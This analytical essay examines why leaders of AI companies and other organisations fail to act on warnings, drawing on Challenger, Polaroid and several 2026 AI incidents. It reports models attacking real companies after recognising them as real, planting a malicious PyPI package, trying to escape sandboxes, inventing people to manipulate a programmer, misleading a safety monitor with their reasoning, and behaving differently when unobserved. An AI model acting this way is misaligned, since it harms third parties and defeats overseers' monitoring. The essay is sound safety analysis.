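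Commitments can raise the threshold for stopping on safety grounds in the same way. In the earlier calculation, stopping cost $200 million and avoided a loss of $20 billion, so leaders should stop once the chance of danger passed 1%. If contracts raised the cost of stopping to $2 billion, the threshold would be 10%. A leader who would have stopped at the first alarm, with the chance of danger at 2.9%, would now wait for the second. If stopping cost $20 billion, the threshold would be 100%, and leaders would have to be certain of the danger before stopping.

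How far this applies to Anthropic depends on details that can't be inferred from the total, such as which contracts it can cancel and whether it can resell spare computing capacity. It also depends on the type of stop. Pausing one training run need not break any contract, because the computers can serve customers or run other experiments in the meantime. Slowing the whole programme is much harder, because the company needs new models to bring in the revenue that pays its suppliers. A company with large commitments is therefore likely to accept short pauses and resist long ones. That matches what leading developers had done by late summer 2026, but pressure from rivals would produce the same pattern.

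A decision that is rational for the company can still be wrong for everyone else. When a company pays to cancel a contract, much of the money goes to the supplier, so society loses less than the company does. A regulator applying the same formula would often use a lower C and stop a programme that the company had good financial reasons to continue.

The leaders also chose to sign the contracts. Committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing before knowing what the next models will do makes it more expensive to stop later. Even if every later decision to continue is sound in itself, it is fair to ask whether the leaders considered, when they signed, that they might one day need to stop.

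We should be able to tell whether bias or obligation keeps a company on a failing course by looking at what changes its behaviour. If founders are defending their own past decisions, a new chief executive with the same contracts should be readier to stop. If the contracts are the obstacle, a new chief executive will make little difference, and the company will be much readier to stop if it can cancel or resell its computing capacity. Shoreham fits the second pattern better, because the company persisted under a new chairman and withdrew when the state changed the terms.

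## How a leadership team's frame decides what a warning means

Even a leader with no past decision to defend and no contracts to honour has to decide what kind of event a warning is. A frame is the category a team uses to interpret an event, and it suggests a cause and a fitting response. Suppose a model breaks into a real company's server during a test. If the leadership team treats this as a network fault, it calls the network engineers, who close the connection. If it treats the break-in as a fault in the model, it calls the people who train the model and may hold back the release.

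A bias, by contrast, is a systematic error in weighing evidence, and an incentive is something a leader stands to gain or lose. Two people can agree on every line of a log, weigh it fairly and have the same bonus at stake, yet disagree about what kind of problem it shows. In the stopping rule, p > C/L, incentives affect the values of C and L that leaders use, and biases distort their estimate of p. The frame determines which danger p refers to. A team might accurately estimate the chance that another test machine has an open internet connection without ever asking how likely the model is to attack whatever it can reach.

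In practice the three overlap, since a manager whose bonus depends on a release date will probably prefer a frame that lets the release go ahead.

### Threats and opportunities

Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson proposed in 1987 that managers make sense of an unclear issue by labelling it a threat or an opportunity. In the original definitions, quoted by George and colleagues, a threat is a negative situation in which loss is likely and managers have relatively little control, while an opportunity is a positive one in which gain is likely and they have a fair amount of control. According to the literature review *Strategic Issues*, researchers have used this scheme more than any other to classify the issues executives face.

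Managers rarely see all of these features at once. They notice a few, choose a label and tend to assume the rest are present. George and colleagues, drawing on research into how people use categories, add that someone who has settled on one clear category seldom considers others when deciding what to do. Dutton and Jackson predicted that the label also affects how much top executives take part in a decision. Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner took up this prediction in *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions* and noted that it still lacked empirical support.

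The evidence for the scheme is weaker than its popularity suggests. Later studies did not find a separate judgment of whether a situation is positive or negative. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* found that the predictions held only for threats.

A test result showing hacking skills that are both dangerous and saleable can be seen as a threat or an opportunity, and both labels at least imply urgency. A leader who treats the same result as a routine fault has less reason to discuss it at all. OpenAI's responders treated their compromised package store in roughly this way in early July 2026.

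### How rival frames compete

Members of a leadership team may not share a frame. For *Framing Contests* (2008), Sarah Kaplan studied such disagreements by observing how managers in one company made strategy day to day. The managers disagreed about where their market was heading and what kind of solution would suit it. They used political tactics to make their own frames prevail, building up the credibility of their frames and themselves, casting doubt on rival frames and the people who held them, and recasting proposals so that colleagues with other concerns could support them. The managers who did this most skilfully shaped the frame that won. Uncertainty also gave people with little power a chance to gain some. When no frame won, managers tended to postpone the decision.

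*When Shared Frames Become Contested* (Altmann, 2016) found that managers who share a frame can stop agreeing on it. Managers from different departments disagreed about how to assemble the new capabilities their company needed, and began to dispute views they had shared.

At an AI company, a research lead may see a model's escape as the result of a badly built test, a security chief may see it as a breach, and an alignment researcher may see it as evidence about the model. If Kaplan's findings carry over, which view prevails will depend partly on who argues well and whom colleagues trust. If no view prevails, whether the work continues depends on which side has the burden of proof.

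### Polaroid's digital cameras

Polaroid, which made instant cameras and film, began research on digital imaging in the early 1980s. By 1989 this work took up 42% of its research spending. Its engineers built a sensor with 1.9 million pixels when most competitors' sensors had about 480,000, and they had a working prototype of a high-resolution camera by 1992. Polaroid did not sell such a camera until 1996, when dozens of other companies were already in the market.

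*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) attributes the delay largely to senior managers' beliefs about how to make money. Polaroid sold cameras cheaply and earned its profit on film, as a razor company does on blades. Davies's lecture slides for an MIT course quote a manager from the study as saying "all the money is in the software", meaning the film. A digital camera needs no film, so within this frame it had no obvious source of profit. Managers preferred ideas such as a digital camera that also made instant prints, because customers would have to keep buying something to print on.

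The belief had served the company well. According to Davies, sales grew by an average of 23% a year and profits by 17% from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. It was also reasonable for managers to expect thin profits from digital cameras. But the frame led them to focus on the profit from each camera, when it mattered more how long people would keep buying film.

Polaroid's leaders had noticed digital imaging and paid for years of work on it, so a lack of attention or money does not explain their failure to change course. A frontier AI developer could likewise fund excellent research on misalignment and still treat every finding as something to fix in the next model rather than a reason to delay the current one.

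### Four intrusions by Claude models

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the three incidents Anthropic found. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where to look.

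In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run it recognized at some point that the company was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most software written in Python. It needed an email address to register, and at one stage tried to get money for a phone number so that it could open an email account. It eventually found a free email provider and published the malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, within an hour. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database.

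The third incident involved an unreleased research model that scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

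### Anthropic changes its reading

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act). It argued that the models had been misinformed and so mistook real systems for part of a simulation. It also expressed "cautious optimism" because the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

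By 31 August Anthropic had partly moved away from this view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 9 September the company withdrew the July reading, judging the behaviour misaligned and saying the models' reasoning had been biased towards carrying on.

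Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognize the evidence, but seldom did so during the task.

The investigators also replayed the incident from chosen points with edited evidence, a method called resampling. When they added stronger signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload every time, though in 22% of these replays the model looked for a simulated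 way to do it. The research model's decision to stop, which was the good news in July, may have been luck, because the model carried on in most replays.

But part of the change did not depend on new evidence. In July Anthropic already knew that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing a real target. It also knew that Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", before persuading itself that the internet was simulated. The July account treated these facts as qualifications to an explanation based on a misconfigured network, but similar facts were central to the September account. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

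One of its automated monitors made much the same mistake. It flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to classify the activity as harmless. A model's own account of its actions can therefore set the frame that others use to judge them.

The September reading has weaknesses too. The replays included the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and other models graded many of the results. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. The July reading also has some merit, since Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly sealed. A sealed test would have prevented these intrusions, but it would not show what the model might do where it has legitimate access.

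| Reading | What it implied | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | Seal and check the test environments, state limits in prompts, watch runs live, supervise partners | Halted cybersecurity tests, then resumed them with live blocking monitors, stronger isolation and rules for partners |
| Misaligned behaviour | Change the training, test for the behaviour before release, distrust a model's account of its situation | Added pre-release tests, expanded alignment training, began making monitors harder to mislead and agreed to an investigation by METR |

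Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, a week before it published either interpretation of the behaviour. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and most of this training had resumed by the end of August. These pauses count as a change of course because they limited a programme, but they came before the company called the behaviour misaligned. On 31 August it was still preparing rules for partners who used Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. The new frame seems to have affected Anthropic's choice of what to fix more than its decision to pause.

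An earlier frame may have mattered more. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic produced two versions. One was trained on tasks it could not complete legitimately and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Staff had weak evidence that this training made models lazy, and employees found the version without it much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the training a mistake. The choice was defensible on the figures available, but what looked like laziness in a product was close to accepting failure, which would have kept Mythos 5 off PyPI.

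Lemieux and Abouzeid object to the word "misalignment" because it is the developer's term, which keeps attention on the developer and hides the failures of registries, platforms and victims. Their point applies to the September reading, which is mostly about Claude. Someone using a wider frame would also ask why a security company's scanner exposed working credentials to the software it was checking.

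### Other frames and how to test them

Leaders may decide that an alarming result came from an artificial test, and they are right if the model stops once it has good evidence that the harm would be real. Mythos 5 did poorly by this standard, since only an explicit statement reliably stopped the upload. Simulations cannot settle the question, though. In Anthropic's imitation of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, but in each of those runs it had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

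In July, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave agents internet access. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that agents built on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The agents even invented people to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. A misconfigured network cannot explain this behavior, because the institute gave the agents access deliberately.

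Leaders are right to treat an escape as a security fault if the model used a connection that should have been closed and would not have tried to break through a closed one. Attempts to break through an intact barrier are evidence that the fault lies partly in the model. In Anthropic's simulated programming tasks, which were not hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its sandbox in 59% of runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70%. A new escape soon after a repair, such as the one at OpenAI in July, is also evidence of a fault in the model.

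Anthropic believes that current training methods can probably correct the failures it found. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, biased reasoning averaged about 4 for Mythos 5 and less than 2 for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The frame that treats misbehaviour as a problem to train away is correct if the improvement lasts in situations the developer did not anticipate, including tests the model cannot recognize as tests. It is wrong if the behaviour returns in another form, or disappears only when the model recognizes a test. So far the evidence is mixed. Anthropic has not found the root cause, and both newer models still did severe harm in about a third of runs of the simulated exercise.

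Another frame treats a warning as proof that a careful company must stay ahead of less careful ones. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure alongside the one OpenAI had made days before. Anthropic had made the same comparison in July, pointing out that it had found its incidents through its own review and that its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight released models it tested carried out the attack.

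This frame is correct if the company really is more careful and its lead makes other developers safer. It is wrong if the company's own incidents are as frequent and serious as its rivals', or if it weakens safeguards to keep its lead. The choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 is a small piece of evidence against the frame, although Anthropic gave usability, not a race, as its reason. Leaders can also interpret almost any warning as support for the frame. They can take a rival's incident as a sign that rivals are careless, and their own as a sign that the problem is hard and needs careful people. Leaders who hold this view should say beforehand what kind of incident would count against it. Whether rivals would carry on regardless is a separate question.

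OpenAI has also read the events of 2026 as a reason to slow down. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote the company as doubting that the industry could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That reading would be wrong if alignment and monitoring improved fast enough to keep up with model capabilities even as companies scaled at full speed.

### Are frames only read back into decisions?

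Once a company has failed, it is easy to find a belief that seems to explain the failure. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) criticized management writers for assuming that analyzing past events reveals how they happened. They noted that executives get credit for seeing the world accurately when the results are good. If Polaroid had made a fortune from instant digital prints, writers might have praised its managers for sticking to a business they understood.

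Tripsas and Gavetti's evidence shows that Polaroid foresaw digital photography, which contradicts the press's explanation that the company went bankrupt in 2001 because its leaders did not. *The Polaroid Promise*, a business history based on archives and interviews with former employees, also questions that explanation. But Tripsas and Gavetti's account depends partly on what managers believed, which is harder to establish than spending figures or launch dates.

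The objection applies less to Kaplan's study, because she watched managers argue before they had made their choices. She concluded that frames are part of the political process that produces decisions, not merely a way for powerful people to justify decisions afterwards.

Anthropic's interpretations are dated, so nobody can later rewrite what the company said in July. But they are public statements and may differ from what its leaders privately thought when they stopped the tests. The September interpretation is more credible in one respect, because admitting misalignment and a training mistake had no obvious commercial benefit for the company.

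A company could test whether frames influence decisions by asking each leader to write down, before an investigation begins, what kind of event they think it is, what they would do about it and which finding would change their mind. If leaders with similar incentives read the same log and chose different responses that matched the categories they had written down, the frame would probably have an influence of its own. If they all chose whatever suited the release schedule and changed their categories to match, the sceptics would be right.

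## Near misses and the slow acceptance of anomalies

People's idea of what is normal can also change without anyone deciding that it should. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts, because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had known of damage to such seals for more than four years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, finds the same process behind this accident and the loss of Columbia 17 years later. She calls it the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to see an anomaly as acceptable because earlier occurrences ended without disaster.

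### Four years of damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings in each joint between segments, a primary and a backup, kept the burning gas inside. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither organization had expected hot gas to touch the rings. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed, which could leave the backup ring without contact. Marshall engineers called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable" in 1979, but NASA kept the design.

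| Launch | Damage | Reason for continuing to fly |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | None given, since nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness reviews |
| February 1984 | Erosion of two primary rings on one flight | By calculation erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in the laboratory |
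| January 1985 | Hot gas got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time | The exposure was short, and there was a backup ring |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its backup lost 0.032 | A weak leak check had hidden the bad seal, so technicians would check at higher pressure |

The original standard allowed no damage. By 1984 it allowed damage up to a calculated maximum, with a margin of about 5%. In 1985 a ring lost nearly twice that maximum, and managers accepted that too because they had an explanation. The calculation assumed that the primary ring sealed, and this one had not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the failure should also have cast doubt on the analysis for the other joints.

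Each round followed much the same formal steps: inspectors found a sign of danger, the organization recorded it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Managers compared the next damage with what they had accepted last time, so the standard could move a long way without anyone proposing a large change. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

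NASA treated the problem more seriously on paper as the damage got worse. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the backup ring might not work, which meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so the agency waived the requirement in March 1983. Managers kept citing the backup ring as a reason to fly. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone solved the problem or gave sufficient reason to fly anyway. He then waived it for six flights in a row. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff marked the problem as closed, by mistake according to Mulloy, while Thiokol was still looking for a solution.

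The leak check made the damage more common. Technicians tested the seal by blowing air into each joint. Higher pressure left more holes in the protective putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the ring through them. As the pressure in the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew of the connection but wanted to be sure that the joints passed the test.

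### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the O-rings sealing the booster joints were at 53°F, and gas blackened the grease between them. Thiokol, which made the boosters, had since tested how well a squeezed ring springs back to fill a widening gap, which it must do within a fraction of a second in flight. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

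The Commission reconstructed that evening's teleconference from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the case for flying. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, was asked to quantify his concern and could not. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

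Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Thiokol came back and recommended launching. Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The burden of proof had shifted to the people who feared danger, as it later did with Columbia. The managers above Marshall who had the final say on the launch never heard about the engineers' objections.

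Thiokol's charts included the history of damage, but in the discussion people compared only the flights with damaged rings. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The flights left out, those without damage, were nearly all warm. The joints between segments had suffered heat damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 19 inspected launches at 66°F or above. The boosters from one other launch in the warmer group sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 250.

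That figure makes the pattern look slightly clearer than it was before the launch, because the Commission drew its line at 65°F after seeing the results. All four cold flights also came after the leak-check pressure in these joints had been raised to 200 pounds. But the difference remains among the 15 flights at that pressure, with damage on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones. No chart could have shown what would happen at 31°F, the joint's temperature at Challenger's launch, because no shuttle had flown with a joint anywhere near that cold. That lack of data alone would have been enough if Thiokol had only had to show that safety was unproven.

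### Why neither escalation nor misconduct explains it

Escalation of commitment requires a failing course of action. The shuttle programme seemed to be succeeding, since all 24 earlier flights had returned, and this success made the damage look tolerable. Normalization of deviance can therefore affect leaders who have no bad investment to defend.

The Commission came closer to blaming recklessness. It concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time", and one member, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's reply that engineering analysis and later successful missions had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. She began to suspect this after seeing Commission members treat NASA's waivers as arbitrary exceptions,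 when they were part of a formal procedure.

Vaughan explains that some signals before the accident were mixed, because a damaged flight was often followed by a clean one, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others had become routine, and a familiar pattern of damage seemed to show that the machine was behaving as predicted. People who had followed every rule also believed they had done everything possible for safety.

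The Commission's evidence suggests two limits to this account. Marshall did not always follow the rules, since NASA required it to report launch constraints to the managers of the whole shuttle programme and it did not. Some engineers also never came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol in writing that the same failure in a joint between segments could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", and in October a colleague's report on the problem began with the word "HELP!" Vaughan's concept therefore explains the acceptance of damage up to early 1985 better than it explains the night before the launch, when engineers objected openly and managers overruled them.

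### How people judge a lucky escape

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm and by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat such events as warnings or as successes. In their first study, participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, rated a manager whose decisions on a space mission ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager who escaped failure by luck about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and the one whose mission failed clearly lower.

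An organization that judges managers this way gives them little reason to investigate near misses, and may even promote them for being lucky.

In later experiments, students ran a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could suffer damage. In one of these experiments, everyone received the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph describing near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to a weaker feeling of danger, which they distinguish from the risk a person would calculate from the statistics. In terms of the stopping rule, leaders could have an accurate estimate of p and still act as if it were lower.

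Students lose little when a simulated rover breaks down, so the effect may not be the same size in executives. The ratings are more worrying because people who had worked on real missions made the same mistake as the students. Tinsley has since written that organizations often fail to learn from near misses, partly because of poor leadership but also for more basic psychological reasons.

Surviving a hazard is some evidence that the hazard is mild, but people can easily give a short run of successes too much weight. If the shuttle's boosters had failed on average once in 25 flights, they would have had a 38% chance of getting through 24 flights without a failure. A clean record of that length is therefore little help in telling a safe design from one that would destroy a shuttle every few years. An AI company that has released a dozen models without a disaster has even less evidence of safety,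 particularly because each new model can do things the last one could not.

### Four mechanisms at AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that frontier developers already show four mechanisms that produce such drift. They draw these mechanisms from earlier research and illustrate them with the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in each of five industries.

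The first is production pressure. Barkett and colleagues say that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle and puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution. The works they cite for this mostly analyse AI races in general rather than following a particular release. OpenAI's decision on 27 June 2026 to let a run continue fits the claim, but its August rule on pausing after serious alarms counts against it.

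False assurance from past success is closest to Vaughan's idea. The argument is that each model that passes its tests and causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. This is plausible, but showing it requires evidence that someone used earlier successes as a reason to go ahead. Barkett and colleagues point to the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that OpenAI's agents could do more harm than the company's controls allowed for, but not why anyone had thought those controls were adequate.

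Their main evidence for structural secrecy, in which an organization's ordinary divisions keep information from those who could act on it, is the public departures of safety researchers. But a researcher who resigns because leaders preferred products to safety may be making a different but serious complaint, that leaders heard the warning and disagreed with it.

The evidence for weak oversight is better. Companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the certification work for the aviation regulator. Barkett and colleagues call this the erosion of independent oversight, but oversight of AI has not clearly eroded, since there was little to begin with. In 2026 it grew in some ways, such as when OpenAI let in METR's investigators. Weak oversight explains why outsiders might fail to stop a drift, but a company can have weak oversight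 without drifting.

Barkett and colleagues concede much of this, writing that "consistency is not proof" and that companies learning under difficult conditions could show the same departures and policy revisions. They also note that AI developers are far more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, but doubt that awareness is enough.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are consistent with this argument. NASA also stopped flying the shuttle to repair clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. A company could likewise halt training after an obvious escape and still get used to smaller anomalies that never set off an alarm.

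Lemieux and Abouzeid object, more basically, that normalization of deviance in the 2026 incidents is still a hypothesis, because one episode per organization cannot show repeated acceptance and no published history of decisions is long enough to test it. The OpenAI episode looks more like people failing to connect signals than like people becoming used to them. OpenAI carried on three times between late May and early July, which could be read as repeated acceptance, but the leaders who handled the July outage were apparently unaware of the message board, so they could not have accepted it on the ground that it had been harmless before. At NASA, by contrast, Vaughan found that everyone knew about the O-rings and their history.

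### What record would settle the question

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies with what was happening at the time. If a company is learning, its policy changes should follow new safety information. If it is normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the language should become more permissive.

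The test is worth doing but could mislead. A company may learn that a threshold was too strict and be right to loosen it. Also, safety incidents and rival releases were so frequent in 2026 that almost any revision came soon after one of each.

A series of release decisions about the same anomaly would be better evidence. For each model, the record would need to include a consistent measurement of the anomaly, the limit the company had set beforehand, and its stated reason for going ahead. The Challenger investigation had all of this, with measurements to thousandths of an inch. Normalization would show up as a growing anomaly, a limit loosened to accommodate it, and reasons that referred to the previous release. A company that was learning might also loosen its limit, but it could name a new experiment that justified the change.

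A model's awareness of being tested is one anomaly that could be followed this way. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. In experiments described by Lemieux and Abouzeid, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in 12 of 20 runs. Claude Mythos 5, questioned about its intrusion, admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. These results are a reason for concern, but they come from different models and different experiments, so they don't establish a trend.

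System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, are the natural place to look for normalization of warning signs. Suppose a developer reports signs of test awareness in 5% of a model's runs and delays the release to build more realistic tests. The next model shows them in 15% of runs, and the developer releases it while promising better tests. The third shows them in 30%, and the developer describes this in the card as in line with earlier models. The last step would be normalization, because the developer is now judging the result against what it accepted last time instead of what a trustworthy test requires. NASA did the same when it accepted O-ring erosion on the space shuttle because the damage was within its past experience.

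A rising percentage would not be enough by itself, since more capable models may be better at recognizing tests. The developer would be learning if it gave its own good results less weight as awareness rose, or found a way to measure behaviour that worked even when the model recognized the test. A falling percentage could also mislead, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

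## Warnings that do not reach leaders, or are not heard

NASA's managers knew about the damaged seals and got used to them. In other cases, leaders never learn of an anomaly, or they hear about it and ignore it. Structural secrecy is when information fails to reach the people who could act on it, even though nobody hides it. With reluctance to report, someone knows the bad news and holds it back. The deaf effect is when a decision-maker hears bad news and carries on as before.

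Suppose a tester at an AI company sees a model behave worse when it seems to think nobody is watching. She may record this in a database that the people planning the release never open. She may keep quiet, because the release is a week away and she could be wrong. Or she may tell the release manager, who thanks her and releases the model anyway. A better database would help only in the first case, and protecting her from dismissal would help only if she kept quiet out of fear.

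### Information that gets lost without anyone hiding it

Vaughan introduced the term structural secrecy in her study of the Challenger launch. Specialists in a large organization know their own part of the work. Managers can't read everything, so they rely on summaries, and each summary leaves out something its writer thought minor. That may be why the debris was left out of the minutes during Columbia's flight, and why the leaders who handled OpenAI's outage in July 2026 missed the significance of the agents' message board.

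Small losses at each level add up. If a doubtful report has to go through four people and each passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time.

Investigators can easily blame structural secrecy too often, because every large organization divides its work and, after an accident, somebody nearly always turns out to have known something. To show that structural secrecy was the cause, an investigator would also have to rule out that this person was afraid to speak, and that the leaders would have carried on even if they had been told.

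### Reluctance to report bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that people pass on good news more readily than bad. They called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they tried to exclude other influences, such as an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger, because they wanted to show that people are reluctant to pass on bad news simply because it is bad.

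A field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), removed any contact between messenger and recipient. The researchers "lost" postcards one at a time on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried either good or bad news for its addressee, and the news was either important or trivial. In every city except Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with good news than with bad, but only when the news was important.

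The finders had no boss to fear, so fear of punishment cannot fully explain their reluctance. Discouragingly, people also held back important bad news, which the recipient most needed. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment with 309 people that compared their reluctance to give good and bad news when the recipient contacted them face to face, by text message or by e-mail. People were more reluctant to give bad news whatever the channel, apparently because they privately dreaded upsetting the recipient. If that is also true at work, an anonymous reporting line will remove only some of the reluctance.

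Fear matters more, though, in studies of workplaces, where people have bosses. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important problem with a superior. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them. Park and Tangirala found that ambiguity makes this worse.

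Rodney Rocha, the engineer who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing, was not easily silenced. After managers dropped the request, he wrote an e-mail calling their decision "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

*Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) links the same reluctance to "runaway" software projects. Smith and his colleagues treat reporting inside an organization and reporting outside it as separate choices. An employee may be willing to do one but not the other, so public criticism of a company does not prove that its managers hear about problems.

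### The deaf effect

The term "deaf effect" comes from a 2001 study by Mark Keil and Daniel Robey of people who audit computer systems. The auditors described organizations that did nothing when told of a major problem in a project. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) tested one possible reason in a role-playing experiment. Participants decided what to do about a failing software project after an auditor reported bad news, and the researchers varied how credible the auditor was. Participants found the news more relevant when the auditor was credible, and those who found it relevant were more willing to stop the project. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant they found it.

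*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes a similar experiment with 105 students. Each played a project leader under pressure from management to put a system into use. They then received a report of serious problems and could either go ahead or hold the system for more testing. Cuellar varied the reporter's credibility and whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job. Both affected how relevant the students thought the report was, as did the amount of risk they saw in the project. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) adds that people are more likely to ignore bad news if they have an illusion of control or think their surroundings are highly politicized. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) reports that men were more likely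 than women to ignore bad news, because they saw less risk and were more willing to take risks.

These are role-playing experiments, at least one of them with students, run by a small group of researchers who mostly worked together. Leaders can also be right to discount a source, such as an auditor who warns about every project. The deaf effect is an error only if leaders judge the messenger by something irrelevant, such as gender or rank, or never check whether the messenger's earlier warnings were right.

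### Fukushima's tsunami estimate

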